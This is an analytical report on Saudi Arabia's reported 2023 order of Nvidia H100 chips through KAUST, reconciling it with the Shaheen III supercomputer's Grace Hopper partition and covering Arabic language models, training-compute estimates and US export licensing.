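# Saudi Arabia's 2023 purchase of 3,000 Nvidia H100s through KAUST

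## What was reported in August 2023, and which chips KAUST had ordered

The *Financial Times* article "Saudi Arabia and UAE race to buy Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions" reported on 14 August 2023 that Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips through King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a state-backed research university. It also covered purchases by the United Arab Emirates. The H100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time, and firms training large AI models wanted more of them than Nvidia could supply. KAUST became the owner of about 2,800 Nvidia "Grace Hopper" modules, rather than ordinary H100s, only in October 2025, as part of the supercomputer Shaheen III. These are probably the chips the newspaper had heard about, but this is an inference from the numbers, and some details don't fit well.

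KAUST opened in 2009 at Thuwal, on the Red Sea coast, as a graduate university for research on food and health, water, energy, the environment and computing. It has run a supercomputer since its first year. In the September 2023 talk *HPC / AI Activities at KAUST & the Middle East*, Jysoo Lee (2023), the university's facilities director for research computing, counted 157 users from 18 other Saudi organisations. The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, had used the previous machine, Shaheen II, to simulate oil migration with a trillion cells. KAUST's supercomputer was thus partly a national one, which fits the newspaper's description of the country buying chips "via" a university.

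The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a GPU can split that work among its units. Training a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, takes so much of this arithmetic that developers link hundreds or thousands of GPUs into one machine. By 2023 the rush to build such models had caused a GPU shortage. AGBI, a Gulf business news site, put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 95 percent and described long waiting lists.

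### The claims and who made them

The newspaper did not name a source for the Saudi order or cite a contract, but its figures came from several groups of people.

| Claim in the August 2023 article | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 H100s, a $40,000 chip, through KAUST | People familiar with the moves |
| KAUST would receive 3,000 of them, worth about $120 million, by the end of 2023 | Two people close to the university's AI labs |
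| KAUST already owned at least 200 A100s, the previous generation of chip | People close to KAUST |
| Shaheen III would start work in 2023 and run 700 Grace Hoppers | None |
| KAUST would use the chips to build its own large language model | Several sources close to the university |
| Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s worldwide in 2023, mostly to US companies | Several sources close to Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC |

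KAUST did not respond at once to the newspaper's request for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment.

The $120 million total equals 3,000 chips at $40,000 each. It therefore appears to have been calculated from those figures rather than taken from an invoice, so it can't be used as an independent check on the number of chips. Nvidia expected to ship 550,000 H100s that year, and the reported order was about 0.55 percent of that number.

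The A100 figure is the easiest to check. KAUST's *Compute Nodes* is an inventory of Ibex, the older cluster on which the university had done much of its AI work. It lists 46 servers with four A100s each and eight servers with eight each, for a total of 248. The inventory dates from 2026, so KAUST may have added some of those chips after the article appeared. Still, 248 fits "at least 200" well, which suggests that the newspaper's sources knew the university's equipment.

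### What KAUST had on order

In September 2022, almost a year before the article, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) announced a contract to build KAUST's next supercomputer. insideHPC's *‘Shaheen III’* described a planned CPU partition of 4,608 nodes, or individual computers, for conventional scientific computing, and a GPU partition of 704 nodes in seven cabinets. Each GPU node would hold four of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, for a total of 2,816. KAUST's own announcement gave the number as "more than 2,800". HPE expected the entire system to be running in 2023.

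A Grace Hopper superchip, or GH200, is a module that joins an H100-type GPU to a Grace CPU, Nvidia's own general-purpose processor. The link between the two is much faster than the one in an ordinary H100 server, where the GPUs connect to an Intel or AMD processor. KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*, which describes the finished machine for users, says each module combines a 72-core Grace CPU with "an H100 Hopper GPU". WashU CHPC's *List of Computational Nodes* also lists the GPU in Washington University in St. Louis's Grace Hopper system as an H100. Somebody at KAUST who called 2,816 Grace Hoppers H100s would have been speaking loosely, but would have been right about the GPUs.

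The newspaper's figure of 700 Grace Hoppers is correct, to within rounding, as a number of nodes. It cannot be the number of chips, because eleven months earlier HPE and KAUST had published a chip count four times as large.

KAUST now gives exactly 700 nodes. According to KAUST, the GPU partition has seven cabinets with 50 blades in each, two nodes to a blade and four superchips to a node:

7 × 50 × 2 × 4 = 2,800

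KAUST's user leaflet *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026) lists the same totals of 700 nodes and 2,800 GPUs. The contract's 704 nodes would not have divided evenly among seven cabinets.

The machine's entry in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, offers another way to count the modules. It lists 574,464 "cores" for the GPU partition. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) explains that the list's core totals include both CPU cores and GPU streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which Nvidia groups a GPU's arithmetic units. A Grace CPU has 72 cores and the GPU in a GH200 has 132 working multiprocessors, so each module should count as 204. Dividing 574,464 by 204 gives exactly 2,816 modules.

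The French atomic energy commission also has a machine with GH200s, which TOP500 (2026) lists at 548,352 cores. That is exactly 204 × 2,688, so the rule holds here too, and the first exact division is less likely to have been luck.

The ranking therefore matches the contract's 2,816 modules rather than the 2,800 in KAUST's documentation. The difference is 16 modules, or four nodes. KAUST may keep four nodes out of general use, or HPE may have filled in the ranking's form from the contract. The difference doesn't affect the comparison with the newspaper's figures, since both numbers are somewhat below 3,000.

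### One order or two

If the 700 are nodes, Shaheen III alone accounts for about 2,800 H100-type GPUs, and the "3,000 H100s" look like the same machine, reported by a different source in a rounder number. The mistake would have been easy to make, because people in AI labs plan training runs in GPUs while supercomputer operators count nodes. On Shaheen III, a user cannot book less than a full node of four GPUs. A reporter who heard "3,000 H100s" from one person and found "700 Grace Hoppers" elsewhere would have had two different numbers and product names, and little reason to suspect that they overlapped.

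KAUST also made an error in its contract announcement, giving 4,608 as the number of CPU nodes in each Shaheen III cabinet rather than in the whole partition. After the newspaper's article came out, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported the H100s and the Grace Hoppers as separate purchases, but Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia and UAE snap up Nvidia chips* confused the two and described Shaheen III as powered by 700 H100s.

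If the 3,000 H100s were separate from the GPUs for Shaheen III, KAUST's flagship supercomputer, the university would have been waiting for some 5,800 GPUs, worth more than $230 million at the newspaper's price. The less publicised H100 order would also have been slightly larger than the one for Shaheen III. On 7 September 2023, about three weeks after the article, Lee gave a talk on computing for science and AI at KAUST and its neighbours to a meeting of supercomputer users in Tucson. He described Shaheen III as a "single unified system" that would take over the conventional work of Shaheen II and the AI work of Ibex. He gave its GPU partition as 704 nodes with four Grace Hoppers each, and listed no H100 cluster. It is hard to see why KAUST would plan one machine for all its AI work while buying another of similar size for the same purpose.

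KAUST gave its own account of the purchase in October 2023, in a follow-up Financial Times article by Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (2023), *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*. The university said that it had contracted HPE to deliver Shaheen III, that HPE had chosen Nvidia's chips for the machine, and that KAUST was not buying from Nvidia directly. KAUST had not yet received the order. This account does not strictly rule out another purchase through another supplier, but the article was about the university's access to American chips, and Shaheen III is the only undelivered machine it mentions.

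The text of the August article is some evidence against the one-machine reading. The newspaper listed the H100s and the Grace Hoppers separately, and it cited two people close to the AI labs for the H100s' delivery date and value. Those people would have known about a cluster bought for the labs' own use. The reported number is also slightly too high. Somebody who knew that 2,816 chips were coming might say "about 3,000", but "at least 3,000" would be a strange way to put it, especially when "at least 200" in the same article seems to have been a cautious figure for 248.

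The difference in dates is a weaker objection, because the newspaper's sources may have been using an old schedule. They expected the H100s by the end of 2023, whereas Lee said the GPU partition would start work in 2024. But HPE had originally scheduled Shaheen III for 2023, and the Financial Times still gave that year.

A separate order of 3,000 H100s should have left some trace, but two lists of KAUST's computers show no H100s. The newest GPUs in KAUST's 2026 inventory of Ibex are A100s. A list that a KAUST research group keeps for its own members includes Shaheen III, with 2,800 Grace Hoppers, and Ibex, with 248 A100s.

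The Saudi H100 machines in the TOP500 belong to Saudi Aramco and are small. TOP500's *Tuwaiq-1* lists 61,568 cores for the larger one. If each of its Dell servers has two 32-core Intel processors and four H100s, the usual build for that model, each server counts as 592 cores, and the machine has 104 servers and 416 H100s. On the same assumption, TOP500's other Aramco entry, with 23,680 cores, has 160 H100s. The two machines, which Aramco installed in 2024, would then have 576 H100s, less than a fifth of 3,000.

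The research group Epoch AI compiled a table of more than 500 GPU clusters, partly by searching news articles. Its only KAUST entry of about this size is Shaheen III, with 2,816 GH200s and an estimated hardware cost of about $130 million. That is close to the newspaper's $120 million, but the agreement means little because both figures come from multiplying a typical price by a number of chips. The lack of a second KAUST entry also means little, since Epoch AI estimates that the table, which it no longer maintains, covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance.

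These lists cannot rule out an order cancelled before delivery, or chips that KAUST bought and another Saudi body installed. But nothing outside the August article points to either, and the article's other figure for KAUST's new chips, 700, was a count of nodes, not chips. It is much more likely that the two figures describe the same machine, counted once by its GPUs and once by its nodes. Settling the matter would take a purchase order or one of the newspaper's original sources.

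### Shaheen III's speed and rank

KAUST completed acceptance of the GPUs from HPE and took ownership of them in October 2025, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025). This was about two years later than HPE had first scheduled, and the transfer took place under the conditions of a US export licence.

The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a very large system of linear equations. The GPU partition reached 122.8 petaflop/s, or 122.8 million billion calculations a second, which was more than the 100 petaflop/s KAUST had expected in 2022. According to TOP500, this was 79 percent of its theoretical peak of 155.21 petaflop/s and used just under two megawatts of power. KAUST's *Shaheen III Supercomputer* lists the CPU partition as much slower, at 35.6 petaflop/s. On a second test, HPCG,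 which depends more on how fast a machine can move data and is closer to many scientific programs, the GPU partition reached 1.2 petaflop/s, about one percent of its Linpack speed.

The Linpack result ranked Shaheen III 18th in the world and first in the Middle East in November 2025. The Next Platform noted that it was the second-fastest new system on that list, one place behind a machine belonging to the Japanese company SoftBank. By June 2026 it had fallen to 22nd. It is unlikely to have dropped much further in November 2026, since TOP500 reported that the new list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the same top ten as in June.

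Linpack is a poor measure of such a machine's AI performance, because it requires 64-bit precision and most training uses 16 bits or fewer. Epoch AI puts the theoretical peak of Shaheen III's 2,816 modules at about 2,800 petaflop/s at 16 bits, which it counts as equivalent to roughly 2,800 H100s.

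## Arabic language models and what the chips could train

In August 2023, the *Financial Times* compared KAUST's planned language model to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. It named the developer as KAUST's Provable Responsible AI and Data Analytics lab and described the lab's staff as mostly Chinese. Two KAUST sources said many Chinese AI specialists had come to the university because they could not study or work in the United States after graduating from Chinese universities on a US trade blacklist.

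The group was small for such a project. PRADA Lab says it now has "more than 10 members", who work mainly on privacy, interpretability, robustness and fairness in machine learning. It doesn't appear to have released anything on the scale of GPT-4.

On 16 September 2023, a month after the article, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data launched AceGPT, an Arabic language model, together with KAUST and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, according to the institute's *AceGPT* page. The mathematician Jinchao Xu led the work at KAUST. Only five of the 20 people who signed the AceGPT paper gave KAUST as their affiliation, and Di Wang, the head of PRADA Lab, was not among the 20. The newspaper's sources may have meant AceGPT and named the wrong lab, but that is a guess based on the timing.

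KAUST told Kerr and colleagues in October 2023 that AceGPT was "an individual research project by one of our professors" and had not run on Shaheen II. The model could still have been trained at KAUST, because its developers used A100s, and KAUST's A100s were in Ibex, not Shaheen II. The developers did not name the computer, which could have been in Thuwal or Shenzhen. It cannot have been the GPU partition of Shaheen III, since KAUST was still waiting for those chips.

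### How AceGPT was made

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts as the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes adapting the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model that Meta had already trained, mainly on English. Starting from Llama 2 avoided most of the work of training a model from scratch.

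They first continued training the models on Arabic text, with some English mixed in so that the models would not lose their ability in English. They trained the 7B model on 30 billion tokens, 19.2 billion of them Arabic, and the 13B model on only 10 billion, 6 billion of them Arabic. The team used 24 A100s and blamed limited computing resources for the small amounts of data.

The team then used instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions rather than just continue a text. They collected about 43,000 Arabic questions from Quora and had GPT-4 answer them in Arabic. They avoided translating English answers because GPT-4's answers differed in substance between the two languages. When they asked in English whether a woman may confess her love to a man, GPT-4 wrote about changing social norms, but in Arabic it wrote about modesty and Islamic teaching. With other datasets added,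 the team trained the models on about 629,000 examples.

The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the main model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To build a reward model that reflected Arab culture, the team showed GPT-4 pairs of AceGPT answers and asked which was better, telling it to consider Arab customs, beliefs and laws. GPT-4 chose the first answer about 80 percent of the time, so the team ran each pair in both orders and kept only the 12,000 pairs on which GPT-4 made the same choice twice. In a check of 800 examples, its choices had a 0.84 correlation with those of human judges.

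This step helped the smaller model much more. On the team's own yes-or-no test of Arab culture and values, it raised the 7B model's score from 42.5 to 69.5 percent, but the 13B model's only from 74.2 to 75.0. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.6. Jais-13B, an Arabic model from the UAE released two weeks earlier, scored 61.4.

AceGPT depended on OpenAI's models at nearly every stage. GPT-4 wrote the training answers, chose between the answers in each pair and graded one of the main tests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions about culture. A test graded by GPT-4 will probably favor a model that learned from GPT-4, and on one such test AceGPT-13B scored slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Arabic speakers judged the same 80 questions, AceGPT won 16 percent of the comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo, lost 27 percent and tied the rest. But they preferred it to Jais-13B 83 percent of the time. AceGPT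 improved on the open Arabic chatbots of the day, but it was a much more modest project than a Saudi GPT-4 would have been.

AceGPT's successor, AraLLaMA, needed far more hardware. Llama 2's vocabulary contains Arabic letters but hardly any Arabic words, so AceGPT had to spell words out, using more than five tokens per word on average. In *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) added 12,800 Arabic word pieces over 16 stages of training, which cut the average to 1.7. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) lists the resulting model as AceGPT version 1.5. Its training used 480 billion tokens and 2,368 Ascend 910A processors, made by the Chinese company Huawei. Xu's group thus trained a model on nearly as many AI chips as Shaheen III has GPUs, about a year before KAUST took over those American GPUs.

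The Shenzhen institute has since listed versions with up to 70 billion parameters. It presents the project as a service to Chinese companies entering Middle Eastern markets. This is unlikely to have reassured people at KAUST who feared that the university would lose its chips because of its Chinese partners.

### Jais, ALLaM and the leading models of 2026

Jais had bigger backers than AceGPT. Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023), who described the model in *Jais and Jais-chat*, worked at the Emirati company Inception, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the American chipmaker Cerebras. They trained Jais from scratch on Arabic, English and code instead of adapting a finished model, as Bari and colleagues (2024) point out in *ALLaM*. The ALLaM model came from the Saudi government's data and AI authority, which makes it a better candidate than AceGPT for the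 Saudi national model of the period.

Researchers have tested all three models on ArabicMMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and general knowledge on which guessing scores 29 percent. Zhu and colleagues tested AceGPT and Jais. Hammoud, Zbeeb and Ghanem later tested the 7B version of ALLaM in *Hala Technical Report* (2025).

| Chat model | ArabicMMLU score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| AceGPT-13B | 52.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
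| Jais-13B | 54.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| AraLLaMA-13B | 61.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Jais-30B (version 3) | 62.4% | Zhu and colleagues |
| ALLaM-7B | 64.9% | Hammoud and colleagues |

AceGPT-13B comes last here, slightly behind the Jais model it clearly beat in conversation. Small gaps on this test mean little, because scores change with the prompt format. In *ArabicMMLU*, Koto, Li and colleagues (2024) got 46.2 percent from the 13B AceGPT model before instruction tuning when they prompted it in Arabic and labelled the answers with Latin letters. With an English prompt and Arabic letters, the same model scored 39.2 percent. ALLaM's lead over Jais-30B is smaller than that seven-point difference, and a different team measured it with different software.

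These scores are now out of date. In September 2026, HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced humain-m3. GDN Online reports that the model has 428 billion parameters and received further training on more than a trillion Arabic tokens. It also reports that humain-m3 had the highest average of the frontier models that HUMAIN tested on seven Arabic benchmarks. The Chinese company MiniMax built the model, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026). *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) reports leading results among open models for the team's 70B model on two Arabic leaderboards, OALL2 and AraGen. The team did nearly all of the training on up to 64 Cerebras CS-2 systems, each built around a single very large processor, and used Nvidia GPUs only for a final round of reinforcement learning.

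### What 2,800 GPUs could train

A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim et al., 2022) used this rule to estimate the computation for Noor, an earlier Arabic model, and reported about 100 trillion operations a second from each A100. At that speed, the 24 A100s would have needed about six days to train the 7B AceGPT on 30 billion tokens.

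Each of Shaheen III's GPUs peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, but it never holds that speed for long, because it has to wait for data and for other GPUs. If it manages 40 percent, the GPU partition performs

2,800 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.12 × 10^18 operations a second

AceGPT-7B needed 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^9), or 1.26 × 10^21 operations. Dividing by the machine's speed gives 1,125 seconds, or 19 minutes. The same calculation for larger models gives:

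| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on 2,800 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT-7B | 7 billion | 30 billion | 1.3 × 10^21 | 19 minutes |
| AraLLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 480 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 | 9 hours |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3 days |
| Jais 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.2 trillion | 9.2 × 10^23 | 10 days |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 46 billion in use | 11.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^24 | 33 days |
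| GPT-4 | Not published | Not published | 2.1 × 10^25 | 217 days |

Epoch AI estimated the figure for GPT-4, since OpenAI has not published one. MiniMax-Text-01 has 456 billion parameters, but each token uses only about a tenth of them, and only those count in the rule.

These training times are optimistic because they assume one successful run on the entire machine, without breakdowns, failed experiments or later tuning. KAUST has many other users to serve and limits each user to 64 GPUs, on which training GPT-3 would take about 140 days instead of three. The Swiss national supercomputing centre and its partners showed that a public research machine can train a large model when they trained Apertus, a 70B model, on Grace Hoppers. But *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how they first had to fix storage bottlenecks and unstable network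 links. Using 8-bit arithmetic could shorten the training times, however.

In 2023 the newspaper compared the Saudi order with the 1,024 A100s on which, it said, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in just over a month. OpenAI actually used an older chip, the V100, though a month is about right for that many A100s. The bigger problem is that the article's claim was about GPT-4, which took about 67 times as much computation as GPT-3. To match that with the reported chips, KAUST would have had to give them to a single project for seven months, which was possible but unlikely for a shared university machine.

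The GPU partition can no longer train a frontier model in a practical amount of time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The partition would need 14 years to perform that many.

KAUST's cluster is still large enough to train good models below the frontier. It could train the 70B version of Jais 2 in about ten days. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that MiniMax trained MiniMax-Text-01 on 1,500 to 2,500 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. MiniMax, which HUMAIN later hired, therefore used fewer GPUs for that model than KAUST now owns. In Saudi Arabia, experience in training models of that size may have been scarcer than chips.

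### What KAUST has trained

The Arabic models KAUST built in 2025 needed very little hardware. Hammoud and colleagues, all at the university, machine-translated about 4.5 million English instruction examples into Arabic. They then used this data to tune existing models with 350 million to 9 billion parameters, producing the Hala family. The largest started from Fanar, a Qatari model. Tuning raised its average score on six Arabic tests from 69.2 to 69.9 percent, though its ArabicMMLU score fell from 65.8 to 65.6. The smaller models improved more, by five to eight points.

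The team trained the models on eight H100s within a budget of $1,000, and spent about $500 more on translation with 12 A100s. Stating the budget in dollars suggests that they rented the H100s. Even if KAUST owned them, eight H100s would be very weak evidence of a separate order for 3,000.

When KAUST announced the GPU partition in November 2025, it promised "Arabic-centric" small and large language models and said research on the machine would start in early 2026. It also listed a digital twin of the Arabian Peninsula's climate and seas, a robotic chemistry laboratory and work on rare diseases, which would all need time on the same GPUs. In February 2026 the KAUST Supercomputing Lab (2026) hosted an online talk by an Nvidia specialist on training language models at lower precision. As of early December 2026, KAUST does not seem to have published a language model trained on the partition.

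KAUST researchers have published work on training with Grace Hoppers, but they did it in Germany. *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues, 2026) measures the energy used to train video and text models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Moving part of the work to the Grace CPU while the GPU kept computing cut energy use by 9 to 14 percent. The researchers ran every experiment on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich with about 24,000 Grace Hoppers.

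## The US export licence, the wait for delivery and the rules on use

When KAUST chose HPE to build Shaheen III in September 2022, the United States had no special controls on AI chips for Saudi Arabia. It introduced controls while KAUST was waiting for its Grace Hopper chips, so HPE needed a licence to hand them over. Licences come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of civilian goods with possible military uses. KAUST took ownership about two years late, and the licence probably accounts for much of the second year of delay but not the first.

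KAUST had dealt with such licences before, because the US has long controlled exports of powerful computers of any kind. The change log in the university's terms of use (KAUST, 2024) starts in 2009. An entry from January 2021, before BIS had any rules on AI chips, mentions the US system of country tiers for such computers. The March 2024 terms refer to "the latest version of the Export License", which suggests that BIS had revised the licence for KAUST's machines at least once.

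### How Saudi Arabia came under the chip rules

In October 2022, BIS introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips, which were aimed at China. In late August 2023, two weeks after the *Financial Times* article, Nvidia disclosed in its quarterly report that it needed licences for some A100 and H100 sales to other regions, including some countries in the Middle East. The government had told the company directly instead of publishing a rule. Nvidia did not name the countries, so it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia was one of them.

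In October, BIS followed with a published rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended the licence requirement to most countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 from 17 November 2023. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, which BIS (2026) labels as its list for missile technology. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Berkeley Lab told its staff in a summary that the rule went beyond China because of the risk of diversion, which means passing controlled chips on to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow.

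On paper, the rule was lenient toward Saudi Arabia. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to exports to any destination except D:5 countries and Macau, which faced a presumption of denial. The presumption of denial also covered buyers elsewhere whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in one of those places. A Saudi university could therefore expect a licence, unlike the Saudi branch of a Chinese company.

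In 2024 Bloomberg reported that a national security review was holding up chip exports to the Middle East, according to 3DTested's *U.S. Delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East*. US officials had delayed or not answered licence applications from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras. They feared that Gulf buyers might resell the chips to China, let Chinese developers train language models on them over the internet, or use them to develop military equipment. HPE was not among the companies named, so this does not show that KAUST's order was delayed, though that order would also have needed BIS approval.

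In October 2024 BIS offered to vet foreign data centres in advance, so that American exporters could ship to approved ones without a separate licence for each order, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. KAUST seems not to have used this route, since its GPUs were exported under a licence.

In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended licensing to most of the world. The main change for a country like Saudi Arabia was a cap on the number of chips it could receive. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS would presume approval until the country reached the cap and refuse licences after that. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced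 that it would not enforce it, so the cap never took effect.

The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left the law unclear. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, read the announcement as restoring the earlier requirements, under which Saudi Arabia needed a licence. But BIS (2026), in guidance issued that May, described its non-enforcement policy as covering licence requirements based on destination, except for buyers with headquarters in D:5 or Macau. Read literally, that could have removed the licence requirement for exports to Saudi Arabia altogether. Lawyers do not seem to have read it that way. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), written two months later, says that countries *outside* D:1, D:4 and D:5 could generally receive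 such chips without a licence. KAUST's transfer took place under a licence in the middle of this period.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the January 2025 rule and restored the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of early December 2026, an exporter therefore needs a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia. The UAE has left D:4 and can receive them without a licence if the buyer is on an approved list. Morgan Lewis expects that arrangement to be the template for other Gulf partners (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026).

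### The wait for the GPUs

KAUST had already postponed the GPUs from 2023 to 2024 when Lee gave his talk on 7 September 2023. BIS published its October rule seven weeks later, so the rule cannot have caused this first delay.

Researchers began using the CPU partition in February 2024. A year later KAUST's *Shaheen III HPC Training* (2025) listed the GPUs as "Phase 2", with no date. Slides for a course on 28 October 2025, KAUST's *Shaheen III HPC 101* (2025), gave a date of early 2026. KAUST also took ownership of the GPUs from HPE in October 2025. By June 2026 the university was handing out a user leaflet with login instructions.

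Neither the date of the licence nor the date the hardware reached Thuwal is public. When exporters asked BIS for more licensing information, it pointed out that US law generally requires it to keep such information confidential. Ownership of the hardware changed in October 2025, but delivery may have come much earlier. Buyers usually accept a supercomputer only after the maker has installed and tested it on site, so the GPUs could have been at KAUST for months while HPE still owned them.

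HPE's deliveries to countries that needed no licence give some idea of how much time licensing added. The Swiss supercomputer Alps, which has more than 10,000 Grace Hoppers in the same HPE design, was also due in 2023 but did not enter the TOP500 until June 2024. KAUST's slip from 2023 to 2024 therefore looks like an ordinary supply delay. The second slip, to 2025, is harder to explain that way. Isambard-AI, an HPE machine at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Grace Hoppers, almost twice as many as Shaheen III. The British government announced it about a year after KAUST signed its contract, yet the full machine was running by July 2025, three months before KAUST accepted its GPUs.

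If KAUST would otherwise have received its GPUs at about the same time as Alps, something other than supply delayed them by about 16 months. Licensing is the most likely cause, given how slowly BIS was handling Gulf applications in 2024. But two comparisons aren't enough to rule out problems with the site or the contract, or a low place in HPE's queue.

### Chinese ties and the fear of surveillance

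Kerr and colleagues reported in October 2023 that those at KAUST trying to obtain the chips believed limiting cooperation with China was vital to securing delivery, and that many had told the university's leaders so. By KAUST's figures, Chinese academics made up 20 percent of its students, 34 percent of its postdoctoral researchers and 9 percent of its faculty. Its president, Tony Chan, had signed agreements with universities in Shenzhen to share research and exchange staff. A month before the article, he co-wrote an essay in *Foreign Policy* arguing that America could not stop China's rise and should give up trying.

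None of this shows that anyone was passing computing power to China. BIS's 2023 rule concerns where a buyer or its parent company is headquartered, and KAUST is headquartered in Saudi Arabia. But an official judging the risk of remote use would have had good reason to ask who would be logging in, especially because KAUST had just launched AceGPT with two institutions in Shenzhen.

KAUST replied that nobody could use its computers without "strict, internationally compliant controls", and that only its own system administrators and HPE's teams had access to Shaheen III's hardware and system software. That restriction addresses the fear of resale better than the fear of remote use, because somebody training a model for a Chinese partner would need only an ordinary user account.

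The university's public position changed with its president. In autumn 2024 Edward Byrne, who had just succeeded Chan, signalled that KAUST would put American technology first and would cut its ties with China if they threatened its supply of US chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. This left KAUST free to keep any ties that Washington would tolerate. Jinchao Xu, who led AceGPT at KAUST, was still among Shaheen III's project leaders in the October 2025 slides, though only the CPU partition was in use at that point.

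Human rights advocates worried more about the Saudi state than about China. Iverna McGowan, who ran the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the newspaper in August 2023 that human rights defenders and journalists were frequent targets of crackdowns in both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and that AI could "turbocharge unlawful surveillance". KAUST's replies in October dealt with export controls and did not address these concerns.

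### KAUST's rules on use

The GPU licence is not public. KAUST has said that it met the conditions BIS imposed, but not what they were. This seems to be normal for chip exports to the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urges the Commerce Department to publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" attached to its later approvals for HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42.

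KAUST presumably wrote its own rules on use with its licences in mind. The fullest set, KAUST's *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024), covers only the CPU partition and Ibex. KAUST's documentation for the GPU partition mentions a separate GPU access policy, which the university does not appear to have published.

| | CPU partition | Ibex | GPU partition |
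|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted research | Listed fields, from desalination to data science | Anything that university policy and export rules allow | No public rule |
| Military, intelligence and weapons work | Banned | Banned | No public rule |
| Users from outside KAUST | Organisation and user both apply; KAUST checks both against US lists | Need committee approval and a check against US lists to use GPUs | No public rule |
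| Use while travelling | No public rule | No public rule | Restricted in D:5 countries |
| GPUs per user | None in the partition | No public rule | 64, unless the user justifies more |

KAUST probably does not allow weapons research on its newest GPUs, despite the gaps in the last column, because it would be very odd for the university to have laxer rules for the more sensitive partition. But outsiders cannot check the wording of that partition's rules, or whether it admits outside users at all.

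Even for the older machines, KAUST seldom says which rules come from a licence. The 2024 procedures attribute one rule directly to the licence, which is that KAUST may admit further organisations if the US government names them in it. The procedures also make all use subject to the licence's conditions but don't list them. The other rules could come from the licence, general US export law or the university's own caution.

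The rules for the older machines admit organisations and nationals from two of the US computer tiers. The second tier includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so the rules do not exclude people for being Chinese. They exclude people and organisations on the Consolidated Screening List, a US government compilation of parties under trade restrictions. KAUST can make an exception, if its lawyers agree, for those who appear only on the part of the list called the Unverified List. The newspaper's sources had said that many of KAUST's Chinese AI specialists came from blacklisted universities. Checking the specialists' names would not necessarily reveal this, because the list contains the universities and not their graduates.

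Outside organisations also sign a form declaring that they do not permit or support certain uses, including work on unmanned aircraft, satellites and nuclear facilities (KAUST, 2025). In October 2025, Shaheen III's outside project leaders came from 19 Saudi universities and 10 Saudi companies and government agencies.

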